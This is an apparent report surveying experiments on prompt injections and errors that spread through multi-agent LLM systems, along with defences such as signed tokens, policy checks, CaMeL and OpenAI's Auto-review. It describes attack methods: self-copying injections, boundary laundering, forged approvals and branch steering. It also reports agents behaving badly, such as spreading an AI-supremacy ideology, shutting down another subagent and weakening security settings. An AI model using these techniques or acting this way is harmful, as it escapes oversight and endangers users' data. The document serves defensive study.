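Even a complete record could not show how far a single message would have spread by itself, because these agents already shared a goal and were reading many messages at once. To measure that, researchers would need to plant one instruction in a controlled experiment and track it from agent to agent.

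## Experiments on how far one injected instruction spreads

A simple calculation shows what such an experiment has to measure. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each manipulated task an agent executes creates *k* new tasks carrying the same manipulation, and that each new task passes approval with probability *q*. From one round to the next, the expected number of manipulated tasks that agents execute is multiplied by

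*R* = *kq*.

With *k* = 3, a reviewer that stops half of these tasks still lets them multiply, because *R* is 1.5. After five rounds, the expected number per round is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A reviewer that stops 80% lowers *R* to 0.6, and the manipulation dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 executed tasks, including the first. To keep *R* below 1, the reviewer must stop more than 1 − 1/*k* of the tasks, which is two-thirds when *k* is 3 and 90% when *k* is 10. Limiting how many tasks one result can create therefore also helps, much as narrower credentials limit a worm like the one on npm.

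A manipulation that stops spreading can still be a disaster, because a single execution may be enough to do the harm. In the invoicing example, the first merge exposed every customer's invoices.

The calculation also assumes that each review is independent. The 80% reviewer might instead always catch four wordings out of five and always miss the fifth. If every copy keeps the original wording, the copies then all pass or all fail together. The expected number of copies in the fifth round is 0.2 × 3⁵, or about 49, compared with 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for independent reviews, even though the reviewer's average score is the same in both cases. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to agents, also treats independence as only a baseline, because shared prompts and model versions make failures cluster. It concludes that *R* must be estimated for each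 deployment.

### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early account of prompt injections that spread by themselves. The injected text includes an instruction to copy that text into whatever the agent sends to the next agent. In most of the paper's tests, these injections did better than ones that did not copy themselves. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the number of affected agents followed a logistic curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Spread was faster when agents shared their full message history, as Defra's agents did.

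Some published values of *R* are projections. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplied success rates of 84% and 40%, measured on two models, by an assumed five contacts per agent, which gave 4.2 and 2.0. With two contacts, the second figure would be 0.8 and the attack would die out.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counted transmissions instead. Its largest simulations had 30 people, each with a personal assistant that kept a private memory and read or wrote documents only when its user asked. The assistants could not message each other. Three of them started with a document containing an injected instruction to remember a goal and include it in documents they wrote later. A service run by the attacker helped keep the copies intact.

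On average, each assistant affected early in a run passed the goal on to between 1.3 and 2.1 others. This average, *R*, fell below 1 only as unaffected assistants ran out. The goal reached 60–80% of assistants when they all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90–100% when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

The goal spread less evenly than these averages suggest. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the goal to nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the document again. The shared notebook in Cursor's swarm carries the same risk, so it is worth checking more carefully than an ordinary message.

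The simulations had no approval step, so they are more informative about *k* than about *q*. They did include a test of one possible filter, a classifier that checked for instructions from someone other than the user before an assistant saved a memory. It caught every affected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found agents harder to influence. In their version of the same threshold, an idea that passes to a new agent with probability *p* tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a queue of tasks, and one had instructions to convert the others to an ideology through private messages. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku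 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily. After one agent began writing to its teammates about whales, a team running Claude Haiku 4.5 set up a whale-translation project, and agents that had started with no interest in whales passed along work for it.

Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

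The two studies differ partly in what they tried to spread, since an ideology is more conspicuous than a preference in a document. They may also differ in how much effort went into finding an effective injection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development runs to find one that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. A longer search may therefore find an injection that works on a model that resisted earlier ones.

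Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of up to ten agents, in which each agent lost its conversation history between meetings and kept only its files. In some chains, the agents kept passing the message on, but its content changed. One message about American dominance turned into remarks about the Linux system the agents ran on. A filter that searches for the original wording would probably miss the later versions.

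### Fourteen kinds of injection against six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often an injection succeeds at one step. They tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results, and the other five agents handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of injection, revising the ones that failed in early rounds. They counted an attempt as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

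All the agents started with written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

- Signing attaches a cryptographic signature to each message between agents, with a record of the agents and task behind it. The receiving agent sets unsigned messages aside.
- Screening checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions in what should be data.
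- Role-limited tools are a form of structural authorization, a check in ordinary code, outside any model, that decides whether an action may run. The retrieval agent, for example, can search documents but cannot run code.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

| Where the injection acts | Kinds tested | Success with instructions only | Best single defence | All four defences |
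|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (screening) | 3.8% |
| Output of a tool | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (screening) | 4.6% |
| Message from another agent | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the work | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the last column, weighted by the number of kinds, average about 3.2%, and Paul and Nandy do not explain the difference. Either figure is a large improvement. By the growth calculation, manipulated tasks would multiply without the defences if each success created just over three new ones on average. At a 4.2% success rate, each success would have to create about 24.

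That conversion favours the defences, because the 50 versions were fixed before the test and a real attacker could adapt to what failed. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The models tested were also old by 2026 standards (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). However, the paper reports the highest success rate among the three models for each kind of injection, so the starting figures look worse than a typical system's would.

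The result for signing is the hardest to interpret. A signature should stop an outsider from forging a message, but one of the attacks it supposedly blocks comes from an already compromised agent, which can sign its own messages. The attached record might help if receivers used it to distrust anything that began with an outsider, but Paul and Nandy attribute the protection to the difficulty of forging signatures. The drop from 31% to 2.8% therefore probably depends on how they delivered the test messages.

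Many experiments of this kind also start with the injected text already in front of the agent. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether an agent searching a large collection would find such text. Across 11 collections, ordinary injected text never appeared in the results of natural searches, while text they had designed to be found appeared almost every time. Laboratory success rates therefore leave out the retrieval step, which would stop a careless attacker but not a skilled one. Cline's triage agent didn't have to search for the injected text, because the workflow gave it every issue title.

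### Robots that share a prompt

An instruction can affect a second agent even if the first never sends it a message. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a system controlling a team of robots in a simulated kitchen. At each step, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini received every robot's observations in a single call and chose an action for each robot. The robots' main task was to put three food items in the fridge. The researchers added a false safety notice to one robot's observations to make it break a mug and an egg. The study had 252 runs, including tests with a single robot, and usually five runs for each condition.

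With two robots, Alice and Bob, a notice in Alice's observations led Bob to take harmful actions in all five runs, although Bob's own observations did not contain it. A notice in Bob's observations never affected Alice. When a third robot, Charlie, was added, a notice to Alice affected each of the other two in three runs out of five, and a notice to Charlie did not affect either of the others.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to Alice coming first in the prompt. They say the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached the notice to Bob. This conflicts with their description of the system, in which the model receives all the observations before it produces any action. Order may still matter, since the pattern held for both team sizes, but the reason is unclear.

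When only Alice had the notice, the model gave most of the harmful work to Bob. Bob averaged 2.0 harmful actions per run and Alice 0.6, while Alice kept working on the groceries. In 13 of the 30 runs (43.3%) with an injection and more than one robot, the team completed both the real task and the harmful goal. A monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have recorded these runs as successes. Monitoring for harmful actions would often have identified Bob as the source, even though the false notice was in Alice's observations.

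The researchers then gave each robot a separate call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. With the notice in Alice's observations, Bob took harmful actions in three of five runs under the shared call and in none of five under separate calls. Five runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Bob had taken harmful actions in all five earlier runs of the same shared-call condition, and if the true rate under separate calls were 45%, five runs would still include no harmful actions about one time in twenty.

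Even with separate calls, the robots shared a planner, and in three of the five runs it read Alice's notice and added harmful steps to the list that Bob received. Bob ignored them. Nagaraja and colleagues think this was because Bob's prompt also contained the original task, which contradicted the new steps. The coder in the invoicing example lacked this protection because it saw only the planner's version of the customer's request.

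The protection failed once the false notice no longer contradicted the task. After 11 unsuccessful variants, the researchers wrote a notice that presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. This notice reached Bob through the robots' shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, Bob acted on it after finishing the assigned task.

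### What a new subagent inherits

An agent that creates another agent may pass on an instruction along with the rest of its context. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrated this in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. A new OpenClaw subagent can receive a copy of its parent's full context, including the chat history and tool settings.

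The researchers gave a main agent a harmless rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the subagent, but it still read the file out when a message contained "popcorn".

If every new agent copies its parent's whole context, an injection in the first agent reaches all its descendants. A subagent might still decline to act on the instruction, but there is no approval step between one generation and the next. If an operator deletes the instruction only from the agent that read the malicious text, existing copies remain and the attack may continue in its descendants.

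Cai and colleagues derive that last point from a formal model of the system, but their experiment tested a related problem. A main agent checked a shared file and recorded that it was safe, while a subagent changed the file. The record was not updated, much as approvals of outdated versions stayed in place on Bashi AI's working branches. In another test, a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices followed an instruction in a message to shut down a second subagent, although only their parent should have been able to do that. A manipulated subagent could remove a reviewer in the same way.

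The demonstrations also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the weakness is in the framework around the model. Cai and colleagues give no success rates, so their results show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start a subagent with a prompt written for its role, so they pass less on to it.

Cai and colleagues propose remedies that follow from the causes. A subagent would receive only the parts of its parent's memory that its role requires, and a registry enforced in code would fix the subagent's permissions when it is created. The subagent would also have to check a shared log of withdrawn instructions before acting on an inherited one. The paper explains how each remedy would have stopped the matching demonstration but reports no measurements. It also notes that a check left to the model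 could fail, and that the framework's code could enforce it more reliably.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

The false belief about a scorer that misled OpenAI's agents in July arose without an attacker. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tried to reproduce this kind of error under controlled conditions. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six widely used frameworks they tested for building teams of agents, every agent did, even in some teams that had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

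*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had suggested that such errors are more likely to spread when no agent has the job of criticising or verifying claims. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this but show that assigning the job is not enough. A reviewer that learns about the data source only from its teammates has nothing to compare the notice with. Repetition can also make errors more likely to spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an agent may take a neighbour's claim as evidence and repeat it, which makes the claim look better supported to the next agent.

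Agents are supposed to trust their instructions, so the 100% figure does not apply to every slip an agent makes. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues put false claims into ordinary messages. A bare claim almost never reached the final product, except in one setting, where it did in 46.7% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final product in 85–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Whether a claim spread therefore depended mostly on its apparent authority, which the customer's claim in the invoicing example gains at every handover.

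How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks built around a central agent, a false notice given to that agent reached the whole team, while the same notice given to an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Errors also become harder to correct over time. When the researchers intervened at the second step of a project, the team had produced one round of work based on the error, and by the sixth step it had produced almost four.

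Xie and colleagues derive a rule for when an error starts to grow. Let *β* be the chance that an agent relying on the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and *δ* the chance that an agent drops it. Let *ρ* be the spectral radius of the network, a number calculated from the list of who reads whose output. The error grows if

*βρ* > *δ*.

They call this a heuristic, but it helps explain how a loop differs from a one-way chain. In a chain, *ρ* is 0 because nothing an agent writes comes back to it, though an error can still travel down the chain once. If the last agent's results go back to the first, *ρ* becomes 1, and the error keeps circulating unless agents drop it faster than they pass it on. For teams arranged in layers, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.92 and *δ* at 0.005, so agents hardly ever dropped the error.

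Their defence is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It releases claims that match confirmed facts and sends claims that contradict those facts back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or passes them on with a warning. The three settings kept the attacker's claim out of the final product in 89–94% of runs on average, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The program relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so a company without a good reference for its own facts would probably benefit less.

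The researchers also switched off parts of the program. When it could detect false claims but not block them, it kept the final product clean in only 3.1% of runs, against 2.2% with no defence, while using nearly five times as much text. Blocking a message protects only the agents that would have read it, so an irreversible action needs another check at the point of execution.

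## An experiment that stopped a forged approval before execution

A check at the point of execution should still work when an attacker has already misled the agent that approves the action. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this on a chain of four agents. They separately measured how often an attack got past the reviewing agent and how often an unsafe action ran.

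### Four agents and two checks

The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to the other three agents in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries out approved actions. The Executor's tools worked on a real database holding the headers of 1,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, so the experimenters could record what changed. The Researcher and Validator ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google.

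The researchers wrote 60 tasks covering 13 types of action and labelled 36 tasks safe and 24 unsafe. They ran all 60 three times per condition, each time with a different seed, a number that sets a model's random choices.

With authorization switched on, the Executor needs two things before it acts:

- A signed token records the approval. It names the task and the resources it covers, and it works only once.
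- A policy check, which the paper calls a policy oracle, takes the proposed action and the resources it would touch and looks up whether the policy permits them. It reads neither the retrieved documents nor the Validator's reasoning.

The signature is an HMAC, a short code computed from the token's contents and a secret key. If someone changes the contents, the code no longer matches, and they can't compute a new one without the key. But the same key both creates and checks the code, so any part of the system that can verify a token could also forge one.

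### Measuring the review and the outcome separately

The Judgment Bypass Rate describes the reviewer. If an attack accompanies *N*ₐ unsafe tasks, and the Validator's genuine review is skipped or overcome in *N*_b of them, then

JBR = *N*_b / *N*ₐ.

The Unsafe Action Rate describes the outcome. With *FN* for the unsafe tasks that ran and *TP* for the unsafe tasks that something blocked,

UAR = *FN* / (*TP* + *FN*).

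The second figure alone would be 0% both when the reviewer recognized an attack and when the reviewer missed it but a later check caught the action. Operators need to tell these cases apart because, when the reviewer misses an attack, a single mistake in the later check would let the action through.

In the first attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaces the Validator. It approves every task without consulting the model and, in the strongest version, holds the signing key and issues a matching token. In the second attack, the Researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that the task is already approved. The table gives averages per run of 60 tasks.

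| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe tasks that bypassed review (JBR) | Unsafe tasks that ran (UAR) | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 24 of 24 (100%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 36 |
| Compromised Validator | On | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | about 21 of 36 (59.3%) |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | about 18 of 36 (49.1%) |
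| The same, with an Observer | On | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 0 of 24 | about 3 of 36 (7.4%) |

The first two rows show the main result. The Validator was equally useless in both, but authorization reduced the share of unsafe tasks that ran from 100% to zero.

### Why a valid signature was not enough

Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately, against an attacker who held the signing key. The token check alone gave the same results as no authorization, and the policy check alone gave the same results as both checks together.

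The reason is easy to see if we write the Executor's rule out. Let *P*(*a*) be the resources on which the policy permits action *a*. A request to perform *a* on resources *s* runs only if

the token is valid **and** *s* ⊆ *P*(*a*).

An attacker with the key can satisfy the first condition for any request, so only the second can still block a forged approval. The key gives the attacker no influence over *P*.

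A valid signature on a request to delete records shows only that someone or something with the key approved the deletion. The signer may not know, or may ignore, the rule that determines whether this system should ever delete those records. Safin and colleagues write that a signature-only system "inherits the privileges of whoever holds the key".

Tokens still have uses that this experiment did not test. An attacker without the key cannot forge one, and a token valid for only one use on one task cannot authorise something else later. That restriction would have helped with the outdated approvals on Bashi AI's working branches. Safin and colleagues expect the token to matter against weaker attackers, but they leave those attackers to future work.

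A designer can also give the key to the policy engine instead of the reviewer. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the policy engine issues a token only after the request passes checks on the agent, the tool, the stated purpose and the origin of protected values, so a valid token shows that the policy allowed the call. Someone who stole the engine's key could still forge tokens, but a misled reviewer could not, because the reviewer would not have the key.

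### A forged approval inside a document

The second attack caused no unsafe action even with authorization off, because the Validator rejected all 24 unsafe tasks in every run. But the attack also made the Validator reject safe requests. With authorization on, it blocked 53 of the 108 safe trials across the three runs, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

The rate was higher with authorization off, at 64 of 108, but authorization cannot have caused the improvement because it can only stop tasks that the Validator has approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the Validator's judgement. That variation was large, with a 95% confidence interval for the lower figure of about 10 to 25 tasks out of 36.

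To recover the lost work, Safin and colleagues placed an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, instructed to remove claims that someone has already reviewed or approved the task. It cannot approve or block anything. It removed the false claim in 97.2% of trials and cut blocked safe tasks to 8 of 108, equivalent to fewer than 3 of 36. They don't report how many safe tasks the Validator blocks when the documents are clean, so some of those 8 might have been blocked even without the attack.

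The Observer also had a small drawback. With the suspicious claim gone, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, whereas before it had approved none. The policy check stopped all three. These trials are few, but they are more realistic than the first attack because the model itself made the wrong decision. Since the Validator had really approved the tasks, their tokens were presumably valid, so only the policy check prevented execution.

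Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the forged approval was conspicuous. A subtler one might have fooled both the Observer and the Validator. This Observer would probably miss the false sentence in the invoicing example, because that sentence is a claim about the software and doesn't mention approval.

### How much of the result was built in

The first attack had a 100% bypass rate because the researchers replaced the Validator with code that always approves. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could corrupt a working Validator.

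The 0% rate for unsafe actions is also less surprising than it looks, because the policy in the main runs copied the labels, so the check blocked every task the researchers had marked unsafe. They therefore repeated the attacks with a separate policy, a short list of which actions are allowed on which resources, written without using the labels. This policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe task ran. This is a better test, but the same group wrote the policy, the tasks and the labels. A company's own rules would probably fit its work less closely.

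The comparison of token and policy used only one seed. This matters less than usual because the forged approval, the signature and the policy check are ordinary code and should give the same result each time. Using only one model is a bigger limitation for the second attack, because the outcome depended on how readily that model rejected tasks. Another Validator might have blocked fewer safe tasks and approved more unsafe ones.

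The remaining claim is fairly narrow but convincing. If the policy is right and every action has to pass through the check, a corrupted reviewer cannot cause an action that the policy forbids. This is close to true by definition, so the experiment is useful mainly because it shows that a system with signed approvals but no policy check, which might look secure, would have failed completely.

Many systems lack such a check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph (which Safin and colleagues used), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. An agent allowed to update a merchant's payout account could therefore enter an attacker's account number, and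 the software would accept it if the format was right.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, compares such values with a list the operator has approved. In one test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. He stresses that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts a request could then also corrupt the rule for judging it. In a task loop, this rules out letting a planner add accounts to the approved list.

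### CaMeL and the boundary between agents

The policy check in Safin's experiment considers what an action is and what it touches, but not where its details came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tracks this as well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a user who wants to send Bob a message and whose agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel:

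1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When it needs something from untrusted text, it asks a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, a term from the same tradition as Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.
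4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the channel. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but the label shows that the address came from an untrusted message, and a policy can block anything from being sent there.

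This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while an undefended system completed 84%.

CaMeL was designed for one agent with a trusted user. In a task loop, an agent's "user" is often another agent, which breaks CaMeL's guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction, and the orchestrator had the data summarised without being misled. It then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, followed the injected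 instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The customer's false sentence in the invoicing example gains authority in the same way when the planner rewrites it as a task. The researchers also prove that if agents can pass the result of one tool on to another, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness as soon as one tool returns untrusted data, however well each agent is protected by itself.

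The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of labelled values, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. The interpreter enforces the split, and the labels travel with the values.

The experiment tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate protection used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were not especially hard for a recent model to resist.

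On a separate set of industrial tasks without attacks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these two losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, while an agent without CaMeL could have added a step after seeing it.

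That restriction is serious for a task loop, where results are supposed to lead to new tasks. Under multi-CaMeL, the planner in Cursor's swarm would be unable to read a worker's handoff that contained tool output, and could only choose among responses it had written beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues limit their guarantee to hierarchies and leave systems with cycles or shared memory, which include most task loops, for future work.

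CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "get approval from the incident team before disconnecting a computer". CaMeLoT turns the whole plan into a formal model and checks it against such rules before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the result shows what the extra check adds and doesn't measure how often plans go wrong. The check can confirm that a plan includes an approval step, but not that the approver will look carefully.

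### Harm that the policy allows

All these designs depend on someone writing a correct policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) explicitly states that its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions the policy permits, and *Agenra* (2026) notes that a monitor cannot enforce a missing rule. In the invoicing example, the merging agent may merge any approved change that passes its tests. The change that removes the ownership check meets both conditions, so a policy check like Safin's would let it through.

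Several experiments indicate how much harm is still possible. *Sapien*, a Google system (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a model write a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If a user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then allows it to pay only a sender and an amount on that list. The researchers assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked whether any sequence of actions the policy permitted would achieve the attacker's goal.

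The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse tools the task itself needs. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks in each set depended on the meaning of what the agent read or wrote. One Toolathlon attack, for example, is meant to make the agent report a candidate's rejection as a strong recommendation when it summarizes interview feedback. The agent is supposed to write that summary, so a rule about files and recipients cannot block a false version without also blocking an honest one.

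Aljumaily and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They ran 156 attacks, spread over 13 tasks, on each of two small open-weight models. The larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, and the strictest monitor, which limited each call to what the task required, let through 12 of the 156 (7.7%). All 12 involved a status report on pressure readings, which the agent had permission to write and the attacker wanted to falsify. This was the only task where the harm lay in the content. If the attacks were spread evenly, there were 12 per task, so every attack on that report succeeded despite the low overall rate.

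Their severity scale gives such a report 3 points out of 10 because it rates only the tool, not the content. In a factory, a false pressure reading could be far more dangerous than that score suggests. In a task loop, a planner might also read the report and create new tasks from it, all of which the policy would permit.

Missing rules also increased harm in a simulation with a fully compromised model. Average harm was 0.69 out of 10 under the complete policy and 1.62 when each rule had only an 80% chance of being present. With the complete policy, adding a simulated person who reviewed actions after the agent had read untrusted material cut average harm to 0.26, but Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume how often that person would notice an attack.

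Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action was permitted. Checking each action against the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60, while a guard that kept a running total prevented every failure. Safin's policy check evaluates each request separately, so it would need a similar record of earlier disclosures to enforce a total limit. In a task loop, that record would have to cover all the agents, since several could each disclose a little and together exceed the limit.

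Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can influence which of its steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but could change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contained, which the paper calls branch steering.

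When code cannot decide whether content is acceptable, Sapien asks a model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. When measuring security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that every one of these checks would be fooled, because the model has to read text that an attacker may have written.

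## An AI agent as approver, and how independent a second reviewer is

A policy written in ordinary code can block a payment to an unlisted account, but it can't tell whether a user who asked an agent to tidy a project wanted a particular folder deleted. Coding tools usually ask the user for permission in such cases. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which lets Codex users send these requests to a second agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports Auto-review's error rates, which can be used to estimate how much another reviewer would add.

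### How Auto-review works

Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the user's computer. By default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it can't use the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything else, such as editing a file elsewhere or contacting a website. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, says that it changes only who reviews these requests and gives Codex no new permissions.

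The reviewer is a separate call to a model (GPT-5.4 at launch) that only rules on the request. OpenAI separated the reviewer from the agent doing the task because an agent under pressure to finish may treat the boundary as an obstacle to get around. The reviewer sees the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, Codex's visible updates and the relevant tool calls and results, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. It has read-only access to look up more information, but rarely uses it. It weighs the possible harm against what the user wanted, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

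If the reviewer refuses an action, it tells Codex why. Codex is also instructed not to pursue the same result by another route, and must either find a materially safer way or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the system interrupts Codex. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use:

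| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox, so there was no review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3.

The 9,280 unreviewed actions matter for a task loop because a harmful edit can be among them. In the invoicing example, the coder deletes the ownership check by editing a file in its own folder, which the sandbox permits without review. The reviewer might see a later request to send the change to GitHub, but it would judge whether sending the change was safe, not whether the task should exist.

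### What the published rates measure

| Test | Correct response | How often the reviewer gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, March 2026 | Approve | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Refuse | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections of three serious kinds | Refuse | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections of all kinds | Refuse | 90.2% |
| Runs from the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test set | Refuse at least one action | 96.1% |

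An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for example by weakening a security setting to make a program work.

OpenAI's 99.1% figure is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved. A high share means few interruptions, but it is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI itself justifies the feature by saying that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so their approval doesn't show that a command was safe.

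OpenAI notes in a footnote that the 99.3% covers only attacks that run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering with data are included. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed. That may be right for one user at one computer, but in a task loop, a small change to a task list or a test record can mislead later agents.

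These figures don't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests, it would have received roughly 7.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions and approved roughly 0.75 of them. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have about 75 such approvals daily. The number would be lower if some of the refusals were false alarms, and real cases could be easier or harder to catch than synthetic ones.

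### Approval fatigue

The argument for Auto-review is that constant approval prompts make people less careful. Some users approve whatever appears. Others write rules that exempt whole classes of commands from review, or switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had exempted every command that runs Python, even though Python code can do almost anything.

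Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone shows little, since most prompts are for safe commands and OpenAI's reviewer approves 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is more informative because it suggests they do push back when they have something substantial to read.

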